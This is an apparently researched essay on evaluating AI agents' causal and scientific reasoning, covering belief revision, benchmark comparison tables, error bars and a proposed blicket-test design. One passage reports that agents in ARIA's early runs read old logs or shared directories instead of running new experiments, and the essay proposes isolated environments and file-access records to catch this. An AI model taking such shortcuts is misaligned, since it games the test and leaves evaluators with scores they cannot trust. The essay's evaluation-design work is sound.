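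### How often do AI scientists change their minds?

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for belief revision in much longer investigations. They ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific areas. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution or working out the structure of a molecule.

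For a sample of over 600 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step of the agent's written reasoning as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and marked how the steps connected. A revision counted as driven by refutation if evidence led the agent from one hypothesis to a new one. Such revisions occurred in 26% of the runs. In 71%, the agent never revised a hypothesis, and in 68% it collected evidence that it didn't use.

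| Pattern, as a share of runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Collected evidence and didn't use it | 81% | 77% | 35% |

The accompanying text gives only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o in the first row. The numbers in the table average 25%, close to the overall 26%, so they are probably correct.

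The 26% is a share of all runs, not a success rate. It includes runs in which the agent met no contrary evidence and so had nothing to revise, either because its first hypothesis was right or because the task was only to follow a procedure. Unresolved contradictions are a better sign of failure, and they appeared in about a quarter of the runs by Claude and GPT-4o.

According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the figure for unused evidence counts runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that runs more tests therefore has more chances to be counted. Claude was the strongest of the three models and tended to use its tools the most, which may be why it had the highest rate.

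The labels seem fairly reliable. Experts who reviewed 25 of the labelled runs agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels. But the labels cover only what an agent wrote down, and an agent could revise a belief without writing that down.

Ríos-García and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the labels. They replayed nearly all of a failed run and let a new agent continue from there. The new agent succeeded at most 12% of the time on the ion and molecule tasks, but at least 40% of the time on a machine-learning task with a clear procedure. The agents seem to have had trouble abandoning a line of reasoning they had been given. In the ion task, though, the earlier steps had also used up some of a limited sample, so success may have been impossible in a few of these runs.

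In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work went from hypotheses to tests and evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and updating it. The paper proposes a protocol that requires the agent to give each hypothesis a probability when proposing it, and to link every later change in that probability to a specific piece of evidence. A reviewer can then see which result led to each change. But the agent chooses the probabilities itself, and real research has no search program to supply the correct ones, so the record can't show whether a change was the right size.

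## How far can a table of ticks be trusted?

In 2023, Xu and colleagues renamed the "belief" column "uncertainty" and changed the marks for ACRE and Alchemy from crosses to ticks, although neither benchmark had changed.

### What the new headings changed

In 2022, EST had the only tick under "belief". In 2023, the heading was "uncertainty", and four of the seven benchmarks had a tick. The two headings don't mean the same thing, although the caption still describes a task that "allows intervention and belief update".

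A benchmark can involve uncertainty without requiring updates, and it can require updates without asking for the system's estimates.

| | ACRE | Alchemy | EST/IVRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence can leave the answer open | yes | yes | yes |
| New evidence arrives during an episode | no | yes | yes |
| The system reports its estimates along the way | no | no | yes |

The 2023 marks match the top row and the 2022 marks match the bottom row, but neither set matches the middle row, which shows whether a benchmark requires belief updating. ACRE shows all six panels at once, so its cross for belief was right. Alchemy's cross is harder to defend, because a player has to update its beliefs to play well, though it never has to state them.

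Renaming "interventional" to "interactive" didn't change any marks, but it made ACRE's cross easier to justify. Zhang and colleagues use "interventional" for half of their queries, in which the system predicts the result of adding objects to an earlier trial. A reader who knew this could reasonably have taken the 2022 cross for a mistake. The cross is clearly correct under "interactive", because a system tested on ACRE never chooses the objects.

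However, the new heading also covers benchmarks that barely involve intervention. *Active Reasoning in an Open-World Environment* (2023), by the same five researchers, gives a tick for "interactive" to EmbodiedQA, in which an agent moves through a simulated house to answer questions about it. The agent chooses where to look, but it can find out a car's colour without changing the car.

### Still pictures marked as temporal

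CURI, which Xu and colleagues added to the table in 2023, tests whether a system can work out a hidden concept from examples. In each episode, *CURI* (Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) gives the system 25 labelled scenes, five that fit the concept and 20 that don't. The system then has to classify 25 new scenes. The five fitting scenes might all contain two or three blue objects of the same size. The concept could then be "all objects are blue and have the same size", "all objects have the same colour" or "there are fewer than four objects". An ideal learner would weigh all the concepts that fit the examples.

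CURI's ticks for uncertainty and few-shot learning are therefore correct. But its concepts only describe what is in a scene, so a high score isn't evidence of causal reasoning, and the table has no column that shows this.

The size listed for CURI is also misleading. Xu and colleagues give it as 990,000 scenarios, which matches the number of pictures that Vedantam and colleagues used to check how often each concept was true. For ACRE, Xu and colleagues count problems instead of pictures. Counted the same way, CURI has 525,000 episodes for each way of dividing the concepts between training and testing.

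The tick for "temporal" is the hardest to justify. CURI's scenes are separate still pictures, and shuffling them doesn't change the concept. The networks that Vedantam and colleagues tested average their representations of the scenes that fit the concept, which discards the order. The tick would suit another version of CURI, in which each object becomes a musical note and its horizontal position determines when the note plays, so a concept about position becomes one about timing. But Xu and colleagues list only the image version.

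ACRE's tick has the same problem, since the order of its panels doesn't affect the answers. Xu and colleagues don't explain the mark. They may have thought of the panels as successive trials, or followed the custom of describing puzzles made of several still pictures as "spatial-temporal" reasoning. If the column shows whether the right answer depends on order or timing, ACRE and CURI should both have crosses.

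Alchemy's tick is much better justified. Suppose the pink potion makes stones smaller and the turquoise potion makes them larger. A small stone dipped in pink and then turquoise ends up large, but one dipped in the opposite order ends up small. IVRE is a borderline case. Its player acts in turns and can base each trial on the previous results, but the order of the trials doesn't affect which objects are blickets.

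Every benchmark in the table except CLEVR has a tick for "temporal". The column only separates benchmarks that show one picture from those that show several pictures or a video.

### Is Alchemy few-shot?

In the 2023 table, the marks for Alchemy and IVRE differ only in the few-shot column, where Alchemy has a cross. The table below shows the number of examples of the current rule and how the systems the designers tested were trained.

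| Benchmark | Few-shot mark | Examples of the current rule | Training on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | yes | 6 panels | 6,000 problems |
| CURI | yes | 25 labelled scenes | 500,000 episodes |
| IVRE | yes | 4 panels, then at most 10 trials | 10 million steps |
| Alchemy, 3D version | no | at most 12 dips per round, 120 per episode | 4.4 million episodes |

The amount of training doesn't explain the cross. An IVRE episode has at most ten steps, so 10 million training steps is at least a million episodes, which is much closer to Alchemy's total than to ACRE's.

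The number of examples doesn't clearly explain it either. Wang and colleagues' ideal observer plans only to the end of the current round, because one round usually rules out most of the possible chemistries and planning further ahead would have added little. It therefore learns most of what it needs from at most a dozen dips, about half the number of examples in a CURI episode.

The best argument for the cross is that an Alchemy episode lasts ten rounds and the score covers all of them, so a player that needs 50 dips to learn the rules can still earn points in the later rounds. Wang and colleagues also contrast Alchemy with benchmarks for "few-shot adaptation". This doesn't support the cross, because they criticise those benchmarks for hiding something too simple, such as the location of a goal, and not for the number of examples.

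A tick therefore seems more accurate, although "few" has no agreed limit. Alchemy and IVRE would then have identical marks, even though they are very different tests. An Alchemy player has to plan how to use what it has learned, whereas an IVRE player has to report its beliefs. The 2022 heading "belief" at least separated them on the reporting of beliefs.

### Why the designers' own row is full

Xu and colleagues gave their own benchmark every tick in both versions of the table. The CATER, CLEVRER and Conan papers also gave their own benchmarks every tick in their own tables. Conan is the detective game in *Active Reasoning in an Open-World Environment*. One character carries out a task and leaves traces, and the system explores the world to answer questions about what happened.

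| Benchmark introduced | Yes-or-no columns | Other benchmarks in the table | Others with every tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATER | temporal ordering, short-term reasoning, long-term reasoning, control of scene bias | 20 | 2 |
| CLEVRER | video, diagnostic annotations, temporal relations, explanation, prediction, counterfactuals | 10 | 0 |
| IVRE | temporal, interactive, uncertainty, few-shot | 6 | 0 |
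| Conan | multimodal, interactive, multi-round, abductive | 6 | 0 |

"Abductive" here means reasoning from traces to the most likely explanation. The two other full rows in CATER's table are IKEA and Composite, which have 101 and 212 videos. CATER has 5,500, and Girdhar and Ramanan list size among its main advantages.

Designers choose columns for the features they set out to add, so we should expect their own benchmark to have a tick in every column. A full row isn't evidence that the benchmark is better overall. If Xu and colleagues had used the columns that Yi and colleagues chose for CLEVRER, IVRE would have had crosses for video and counterfactuals. In Xu and colleagues' own columns, CLEVRER has only one tick.

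Such tables probably disagree mostly because they use different columns, not because their entries are wrong. The CATER and CLEVRER tables both include two older video benchmarks, TGIF-QA and MovieQA, and both give them a tick for temporal order.

The tables still help a designer explain quickly what a new benchmark adds. Xu and colleagues' table does this well for IVRE, which combines uncertainty, few-shot learning and interaction. ACRE and CURI have the first two but aren't interactive, and Alchemy is interactive but, according to the table, not few-shot.

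A table can also show which combinations nobody has tested. The columns for interaction, uncertainty and few-shot learning allow eight combinations, and the seven benchmarks cover only four. Some of the others may not be worth testing. For example, if nothing is uncertain, there is no reason to experiment to learn a new rule.

Other gaps may only reflect which benchmarks the researchers included. The table has no interactive benchmark without uncertainty or few-shot learning, but PHYRE, from 2019, arguably fits that description. As Melnik and colleagues describe it, the player places a ball in a two-dimensional puzzle and watches whether two objects end up touching. The player can see the whole scene, and the laws of motion are the same in every puzzle.

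### The same ticks, different difficulty

Xu and colleagues also changed how their benchmark generates episodes. Each episode had three to eight blickets in 2022 and one to four in 2023, and the number of objects in each context panel also changed. Neither change affected the benchmark's ticks.

Episodes with fewer blickets are probably easier, because a dark machine rules out every object on it, while a lit one only shows that at least one of them is a blicket. Suppose a panel shows three objects chosen at random from nine. The machine stays dark 42% of the time if two of the nine are blickets, but only 1% of the time if six are.

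Difficulty settings can also change which system does best. Xu and colleagues tried a smaller version with seven objects and at most three blickets. In the table below, DDPG-FF is a learning agent that carries only its stated beliefs from one step to the next, without a record of earlier trials.

| Player | Nine objects, one to four blickets | Seven objects, at most three blickets |
|---|---|---|
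| Search-Naive | 83.80% | 100% |
| Bayes | 43.03% | 71.92% |
| Search-Random | 34.15% | 54.53% |
| DDPG-FF | 32.47% | 90.08% |
| Random | 1.87% | 7.61% |

The Bayes program solved about 11 percentage points more episodes than DDPG-FF when there were nine objects, but 18 points fewer when there were seven. Xu and colleagues warn that the seven-object version may allow shortcuts, because even random or one-at-a-time trials can resolve much of the uncertainty.

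Similarly, in CATER, the better method depended on how many cells Girdhar and Ramanan used in the grid for locating the snitch. On a grid of 16 cells, a network with an LSTM found the snitch in 56.4% of videos, compared with 41.8% for a conventional tracker. On a grid of 64 cells, the network scored 17.5% and the tracker 28.6%. The task still required memory and attention to order, but the finer grid favoured the tracker because it followed the snitch's exact position.

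CURI includes a way to measure one kind of difficulty without testing any particular model. Vedantam and colleagues calculate the scores of two ideal learners, one with access to all the concepts used in training and testing and the other with access only to those used in training. The difference between their scores, called the compositionality gap, shows how much a system would gain from considering concepts that weren't in its training.

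When training and testing use the same concepts, the gap is zero. It is largest when the test concepts refer to colours or shapes that no training concept mentioned. The gap also depends on the choice of examples. In the harder version, the scenes that don't fit the concept fit a rival concept that also describes all five fitting scenes. Replacing these non-fitting scenes with random ones reduced the gap by about 5.5 percentage points on average, but a table of ticks would be the same for both versions.

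### Why scores from different benchmarks don't form a ranking

GPT-4 answered 64% of ACRE's queries correctly in Qiu and colleagues' tests, but solved only 26% of IVRE episodes. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, so the gap is not evidence that choosing experiments is much harder for the model than interpreting finished ones. Random guessing gets a third of ACRE's queries right, while an IVRE episode counts as solved only if the player classifies all nine objects correctly. When Qiu and colleagues counted only ACRE problems with all four queries right, GPT-4 scored 28%, about the same as on IVRE.

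One way to correct for guessing is to rescale the scores so that guessing gets 0% and a perfect system gets 100%. If s is the score and c is the score from guessing, the rescaled score is (s − c) / (100 − c). For ACRE queries, this gives (64 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3), or 46%. For whole ACRE problems, it gives (28 − 1.19) / (100 − 1.19), or 27%. Both results come from the same answers, so correcting for chance doesn't make different metrics comparable.

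Even within CATER, a score of 50% would be below chance for recognising single actions but about 18 times chance on the snitch task. Alchemy's scores aren't percentages, so they mean little without the scores of the random heuristic and the ideal observer for comparison.

Differences in training also make scores harder to compare. GPT-4 answered ACRE's problems without practice, while Zhang and colleagues' networks trained on thousands of them. In the 3D version of Alchemy, Wang and colleagues' agents couldn't score above zero until they had practised with a single fixed chemistry and extra rewards for using potions. With a different training plan, the same benchmark could have looked impossible.

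Despite these problems, readers can compare systems on the same benchmark if the settings, metric and training are similar. But a system's scoring 60% on one benchmark and 30% on another doesn't necessarily mean that the second is harder for that system.

### The table in words

Melnik and colleagues compare physical-reasoning benchmarks using short descriptions, such as "Make objects touch" for PHYRE's task. Descriptions leave things out too. The entry for CATER's task mentions recognising combinations of movements but not finding the snitch. But a description is easier to check against the benchmark than a tick, because the reader doesn't first have to guess what a heading means.

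The table below describes the original five benchmarks and IVRE in this way. The last column gives reference scores for guessing or random play, which can't be compared across rows.

| Benchmark | Role of time | What the system does | What is uncertain, and when evidence arrives | Examples of a new rule | Score from guessing or random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | none; one still picture | answers questions about the picture | nothing; the picture contains the answer | none; no new rule | about 50% on yes-or-no questions, 12.5% on colours |
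| CLEVRER | motion and the order of collisions | answers questions, including some about removing an object | events after the video or after a change; no further evidence | none; the same physics in every video | 29.2% on descriptive questions; about 50% per option on the others |
| CATER | order of movements, some of which hide the snitch | labels movements and locates the snitch | where a hidden snitch is; the video contains the evidence | none; the same rules in every video | 2.8% accuracy on the snitch; 56.2% and 19.5% mean average precision on actions and pairs |
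| ACRE | none; the panels can be in any order | predicts the machine's state for sets of objects it didn't choose | which objects are blickets; all evidence at the start | six panels | 33.3% of queries, 1.19% of whole problems |
| Alchemy | order of dips matters; rounds last 60 seconds in the 3D version | chooses which stones to dip in which potions, and which to cash in | the chemistry; evidence after each dip | at most 12 dips per round, for ten rounds | 145.7 points (ideal observer: 284.4) |
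| IVRE | trials happen in turn, but their order doesn't affect the answer | chooses objects to test and reports its beliefs at every step | which objects are blickets; some evidence at the start, more after each trial | four panels, then at most ten trials | 1.87% of episodes |

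## How should such a comparison be used to design an evaluation?

A comparison of benchmarks shows which features designers have already tried and which combinations are missing, but which features a new evaluation needs depends on the claim its results have to support.

### From a claim to a test

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions covered ideas that researchers disagree about. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed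 only moderately.

"Causal reasoning" is one of those disputed ideas. A designer can make it testable in six steps:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. List the abilities that the claim implies.
3. For each ability, choose a feature of the test that a system can't handle without it.
4. Name the easier strategies that could earn the same score.
5. Add a control that would expose each of those strategies.
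6. Before running the test, write down what each pattern of results would mean.

The claim "this agent understands causes" fails at step 1. A more useful claim is that the agent can find out from pictures, by doing its own experiments, which objects operate an unfamiliar machine and whether one of them is enough or two are needed. This implies that the agent can read the pictures, draw the right conclusions from results, choose informative trials, and give up a rule that the evidence contradicts.

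The comparison then shows which parts an evaluation can take from existing benchmarks. ACRE provides pictures, along with evidence that the system didn't choose. EST also lets the system choose trials and has it state its beliefs, and Alchemy provides an ideal observer. None of the six has a machine that may follow either an OR rule or an AND rule, so that part has to come from the psychology experiments and their text versions. The evaluation can leave out moving objects, because they would add ways to fail that are unrelated to the claim.

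### Which control excludes which explanation

| Other explanation for the result | Control | What would support that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The wording or format gives away the answer | the same questions with blank pictures | a score above guessing |
| The system only counts how often each object was on a lit machine | a program that does nothing else | both make the same mistakes |
| Any trials would have been good enough | random trials, interpreted by an exact program | about the same score |
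| The evidence doesn't settle the answer | an ideal observer | the ideal observer fails too |
| The system misread the pictures | a matched symbolic version | a higher score with text |
| The system couldn't work out the rule | supplying the true rule | a much higher score |
| The system learned only these particular rules | held-out rules | a much lower score on them |
| The instructions or limits are unreasonable | people with the same instructions and limits | people fail too |

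The blank-picture control has to remove the picture completely. Hoang and Hasan call one of their conditions the "Text-Only Probe", but the model still receives the photograph and only the answer is text.

Matched visual and symbolic versions present every problem in both forms, so neither set can be harder by accident. The text must contain the same facts as the picture and no others. Always listing the blickets first, for instance, would give away the answer. A gap between the versions shows that the pictures cause difficulty, but the agent may be misidentifying objects or failing to use what it has correctly identified. Asking it to list what is on the machine helps to tell these problems apart. Pratama and colleagues similarly criticize visual benchmarks that score only the answers, because those scores can't distinguish errors of perception from bad causal reasoning.

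Held-out rules are an important control because, according to a review in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, earlier learning agents mastered the causal structures they had trained on but couldn't handle new ones.

For questions about interventions, it is also useful to include a placebo, a change that should have almost no effect. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used saved games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. They changed something in a saved game, such as a civilization's treasury, and compared how the game continued with and without the change. They also made placebo changes. The language models they tested altered their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real change. In the main setting, all eleven models would have estimated the size of the effects better by always predicting no effect.

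### An illustrative specification

The design below illustrates how to apply the procedure to a current vision-language agent. It is not an existing benchmark, and a pilot study would probably change some of the numbers.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Objects | six, of which exactly two are blickets |
| Rules | OR or AND, equally likely |
| What the agent knows | the number of blickets and both possible rules |
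| Form | a picture after each trial, or the same facts in text |
| Active condition | the agent chooses up to eight trials |
| Passive condition | the agent sees up to five trials that a reference program chose |
| Main run | 200 sets of objects × 2 rules × 2 forms × 2 conditions = 1,600 episodes |
| Control runs | 200 episodes each with blank pictures, the true rule supplied, different wording, and a held-out rule |
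| People | 200 adults, each playing one active episode with pictures |
| Main score | share of episodes with both blickets and the rule correct; guessing gives 1 in 30, or 3.3% |

There are 15 possible pairs of blickets and two rules, so an episode starts with 30 equally likely explanations. Four trials can produce only 2⁴ = 16 different sequences of results, which isn't enough to tell 30 explanations apart. Five well-chosen trials always are. Suppose the objects are A to F, and B and C are blickets under the AND rule:

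| Trial | On the machine | Correct probability that it will light | Result | Explanations left | Probability of the AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.50 | lit | 15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | A, D | 0.47 | dark | 8 | 0.38 |
| 3 | A, B | 0.50 | dark | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | C | 0.50 | dark | 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | A, C | 0.50 | dark | 1 | 1.00 |

The first result favours the OR rule by four to one, but the later results overturn it, so the episode tests belief revision as well as the choice of trials.

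A program that only counts how often the machine lit with each object on it would also pick B and C here. The machine lit in one of B's two trials and one of C's three, the best records of the six objects. But suppose C had lit the machine in trial 4, and E had then failed to light it alone. Under the OR rule, the blickets would have to be C and F, and counting would miss F because F was never on the machine. The designer should therefore run the counting program on every problem and report the agent's results separately for the problems the program gets wrong.

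Eight trials leave some room for poor choices. If a coin toss decided whether each object went on the machine, an average of 2.8 wrong explanations would still fit the results after five trials, and about one after eight. An exact reasoner could then solve at least half of the episodes after eight random trials. The agent should give its current answer after every trial so that the designer can also score it after five, when choosing trials well makes more difference.

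Eight trials may be too few for people. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues gave adults only four objects and no fixed limit on trials, and the adults ran an average of 9.6 trials under the AND rule and 6.4 under the OR rule. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children performed about 12 actions whichever rule the machine followed. If most people fail in a pilot, the limit is too low.

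The text version might instead be too easy for the strongest models, since GPT-5 already solved 22 of 24 AND episodes with four objects. Using twelve objects would make it harder, but there would then be 132 possible explanations and even the best player would sometimes need eight trials, so the trial budget would also have to grow.

### Measuring more than the final answer

Before each trial, the agent gives the probability that the machine will light. The designer compares this with the correct probability given the same evidence. A single prediction can reveal beliefs that separate probabilities for each object leave out, such as the belief that at least one of two objects must be a blicket. After each trial, the agent also gives the probability that the machine follows the AND rule. These questions might help the agent reason, so the designer should run some extra episodes without them.

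The designer also scores each chosen trial by its expected information. For example, starting with three objects has an expected yield of 1 bit, compared with 0.65 bits for starting with one. GX-Chen and colleagues found that a model's final accuracy was more closely related to the total information it gathered than to the number of different placements it tried.

An agent in the passive condition should make forecasts about the trials it will see, without proposing its own. Samiei and colleagues had one group of adults propose trials but showed them the results of someone else's. Under the AND rule, only 12% of this group identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who simply watched. The mismatch between proposals and results probably confused the group that proposed trials.

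Each human participant should play only one scored episode, because people would remember earlier ones, whereas the agent starts every episode afresh. Participants should also have a written record of their trials, since the agent has one in its prompt. The human baseline should include everyone who finishes. Samiei and colleagues also compared models with "top" humans, defined as those who got everything right, which guaranteed the group perfect accuracy.

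### How many episodes are enough?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions it could have included. If a system solves a share s of n independent episodes, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the system's true success rate probably lies within about two standard errors of s.

In Samiei and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini solved 15 of 24 AND episodes, or 62.5%. The formula gives a margin of error of plus or minus 19 points. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the 24 episodes consisted of six pairs of blickets with four runs each. If the model tended to give the same answer on all four runs of a pair, the repeats added little information.

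Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. For GPT-5's score of 24 out of 24 under the OR rule, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true success rate of 86% would get a perfect score about one time in forty.

To choose a sample size, the designer has to decide how small a difference matters. Suppose the aim is to detect a 10-point gap between text and pictures. Using the same problems in both forms helps, because problems that the agent solves in both, or in neither, add nothing to the gap. Let b be the share it solves only with text and c the share it solves only with pictures. The number of problems needed is:

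n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If b is 15% and c is 5%, n is 149. The specification has 200 problems for each rule, which raises the chance of detecting that gap to about 90%. If each form used different problems and the scores were 80% and 70%, the designer would need about 290 problems per form. Comparing two gaps is harder, because the gap would have to be about 12 points larger under the AND rule than under the OR rule to show that pictures cause more trouble under AND.

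Running each problem several times would reduce the error from randomness in the agent's answers, but not the error from the choice of problems. Since new problems take almost no effort to generate, it is better to use those runs on new problems instead. Samiei and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance affects their wording, to zero. Miller advises against this if the only aim is to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores differ more from question to question. Some variation may remain even at zero temperature. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware and the test environment as sources of variation.

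### What each pattern would mean

| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| High with text, low with pictures | The agent can reason about the problem but misreads the pictures or can't use what it sees. |
| High when passive, low when active | It interprets good evidence correctly but chooses uninformative trials. |
| Low in both conditions, even with text | It draws wrong conclusions from sufficient evidence. |
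| High for OR, low for AND, even when passive | It holds on to the OR rule or misreads the evidence against it. |
| High for OR and AND, low for the held-out rule | It can choose between rules it knows about but not work out a new one. |
| Above 3.3% with blank pictures, by more than chance allows | The prompt or the software reveals something about the answer. |
| High everywhere except with blank pictures | The claim holds for small machines that never misfire. |

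Other measures can check these interpretations. If an agent scores low only in the active condition, its trials should have yielded little information. If the trials were informative, the agent may have lost track of their results during the episode. Showing the same trials to a fresh copy of the agent would test this.

If an agent scores poorly only on the passive AND episodes, the designer can repeat them with the true rule supplied. If the score rises sharply, the agent could use the rule but hadn't inferred it. Otherwise it probably has trouble reading or combining the results.

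In the held-out set, one object could prevent the machine from lighting. The designer would tell the agent that other rules are possible and ask it to predict the results of ten new placements instead of naming the rule. The designer should keep this rule private, since a published rule is no longer held out for future models.

### Familiar tasks, tools and old logs

Current models may have been trained on descriptions of blicket experiments. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) contains complete blicket questions with GPT-3's answers, and *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) contains prompts about OR and AND machines. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested Google's language model LaMDA on tasks from developmental psychology, including blicket tasks, and found that it did worst on causal reasoning. Newer models do far better,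 but their scores alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from having seen such tasks in training.

Samiei and colleagues called their blickets "nexioms" to reduce this problem. But a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it is easy to recognise under any name. A stronger check is to give the agent the same hidden problems in a different setting, such as valves that start a pump. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* similarly uses more abstract wording to test whether models' causal judgements are robust.

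Familiarity with blicket problems can give a model a method for solving them, but not the answers to newly generated ones. Whether having learned the method matters depends on the claim being tested. An agent with a good method for OR and AND machines can solve them, but only testing it on the held-out rule shows whether it can handle a rule it hasn't learned.

The test setup is another threat to validity, as the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. In the blicket test, the most important choice is whether the agent can run code. A short program can list all 30 explanations and find the best next trial, so an agent with code mainly has to read the pictures and write that program. The test is worth running both with and without code, but the two sets of results support different claims.

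Giving agents more tools doesn't always raise their scores. In one task from *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), by the British research funding agency ARIA, agents looked for the best mixture of 40 ingredients, with a penalty for each experiment. Each model made 50 attempts with each of four setups, and letting agents write code or keep notes on strategy from earlier attempts helped surprisingly little. Writing code was sometimes useful, but it also led some agents into long debugging sessions.

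ARIA also tested whether agents could discover the laws of five invented worlds. In June 2026, it reported that agents in early runs sometimes tried to read old logs or shared directories, when these were visible, instead of relying on new experiments. It then isolated the runs and restricted the agents' memory. ARIA doesn't report how often this happened or how much it changed the scores, but even a few cases would mean the runs were not independent.

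The blicket test would be especially vulnerable to leaks because each set of objects appears in eight episodes, so an agent that found a log from one could identify the blickets in the other seven. Each episode should run in a fresh, isolated environment, with the hidden rule on a separate computer that returns only the results of trials. Changing the objects' colours and labels between episodes would make a leaked log less useful, and a record of the files an agent opens would show whether it had looked for one.

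ARIA's scoring measures something different from the blicket test's. ARIA counted each model's best result from three runs and did not penalize models for proposing wrong laws. An agent that finds a law in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of finding it at least once in three runs. This scoring is a reasonable way to measure what an agent can achieve, but not how reliably it does so.

### Do synthetic scores predict real work?

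A carefully controlled blicket test might still show little about how an agent would perform in a laboratory. A study of commonsense benchmarks gives some reason for concern. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open models on four such benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should require similar knowledge. The benchmark scores consistently predicted the models' relative performance on only two of the eight tasks, one about false beliefs and one about physical events. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a benchmark and a task. After they controlled for model size, model family and scores on other kinds of tests, no correlation was statistically significant.

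They also tested four revised benchmarks designed to fix flaws in the originals. Gevers and Daelemans had worked on one of these themselves. The revisions were no better than the originals at predicting performance on the eight tasks. Removing shortcuts makes a score easier to interpret, but not necessarily a better predictor.

However, the eight tasks were themselves multiple-choice tests, and one had only 31 questions. Small tests give noisy scores, which weakens any correlation, and 23 models are few for an analysis with so many controls. The study is good evidence against assuming that a benchmark score carries over to other tasks, but it doesn't show that these scores are useless.

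*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) reports that models' scores on earlier ARC-AGI tests didn't match their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This mismatch is weaker evidence, because people may prefer an answer for its style or helpfulness, which a reasoning test isn't meant to measure.

CivWorldBench provides the most encouraging evidence. Its overall score had correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with three leaderboards for forecasting real events. But each comparison included only four to six models, and with four models, a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten. Li and colleagues also combined the comparisons and found a correlation of 0.73, which is unlikely to be chance. But the score correlated about as strongly (0.76) with an index of general ability, so the benchmark may mostly measure how capable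 a model is overall.

The overall score also mixes ordinary forecasting with questions about hidden facts and interventions, so it doesn't show that the causal questions predict anything. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this by having four models advise another model playing Freeciv. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting, but on average its advice made the player's plans slightly worse. The models' ranking on hidden facts exactly matched their ranking by how much their advice helped, but their ranking on interventions didn't. With four models, an exact match would occur by chance 1 time in 24, and the test used a game rather than real work.

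None of these studies compares scores on a blicket test, or on any of the six visual benchmarks, with performance on realistic causal problems.

One defence of synthetic tests is that they are meant to locate the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues accept that Alchemy is simpler than real tasks, but say that its structure could not otherwise be fully known. Knowing the structure let them build an ideal observer and find that their agent failed at inference. In a real laboratory, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a project could have failed because of bad reasoning, bad data or bad luck.

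This argument supports using such tests for diagnosis, but not for deciding whether an agent is ready for a job. A low score is a warning, because an agent that can't find two causes among six objects with complete evidence may well have trouble when the evidence is noisy. A high score is less informative, because the blicket test doesn't include selection bias, measurement error or hidden confounders, which are common in real research. Chen and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks for AI scientists don't explicitly include them either.

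Designers could test the connection directly by pairing the blicket test with a realistic task that has the same structure. For example, a program might crash only when two of its settings are on together, and the agent would have to find them with a limited number of test runs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standards for the results. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Scores on the blicket test should therefore predict success at finding the two settings better than scores on, say, a general knowledge test do.

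Such a study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, which is many more than most comparisons include. It would need more if several models came from the same family and tended to make the same mistakes.
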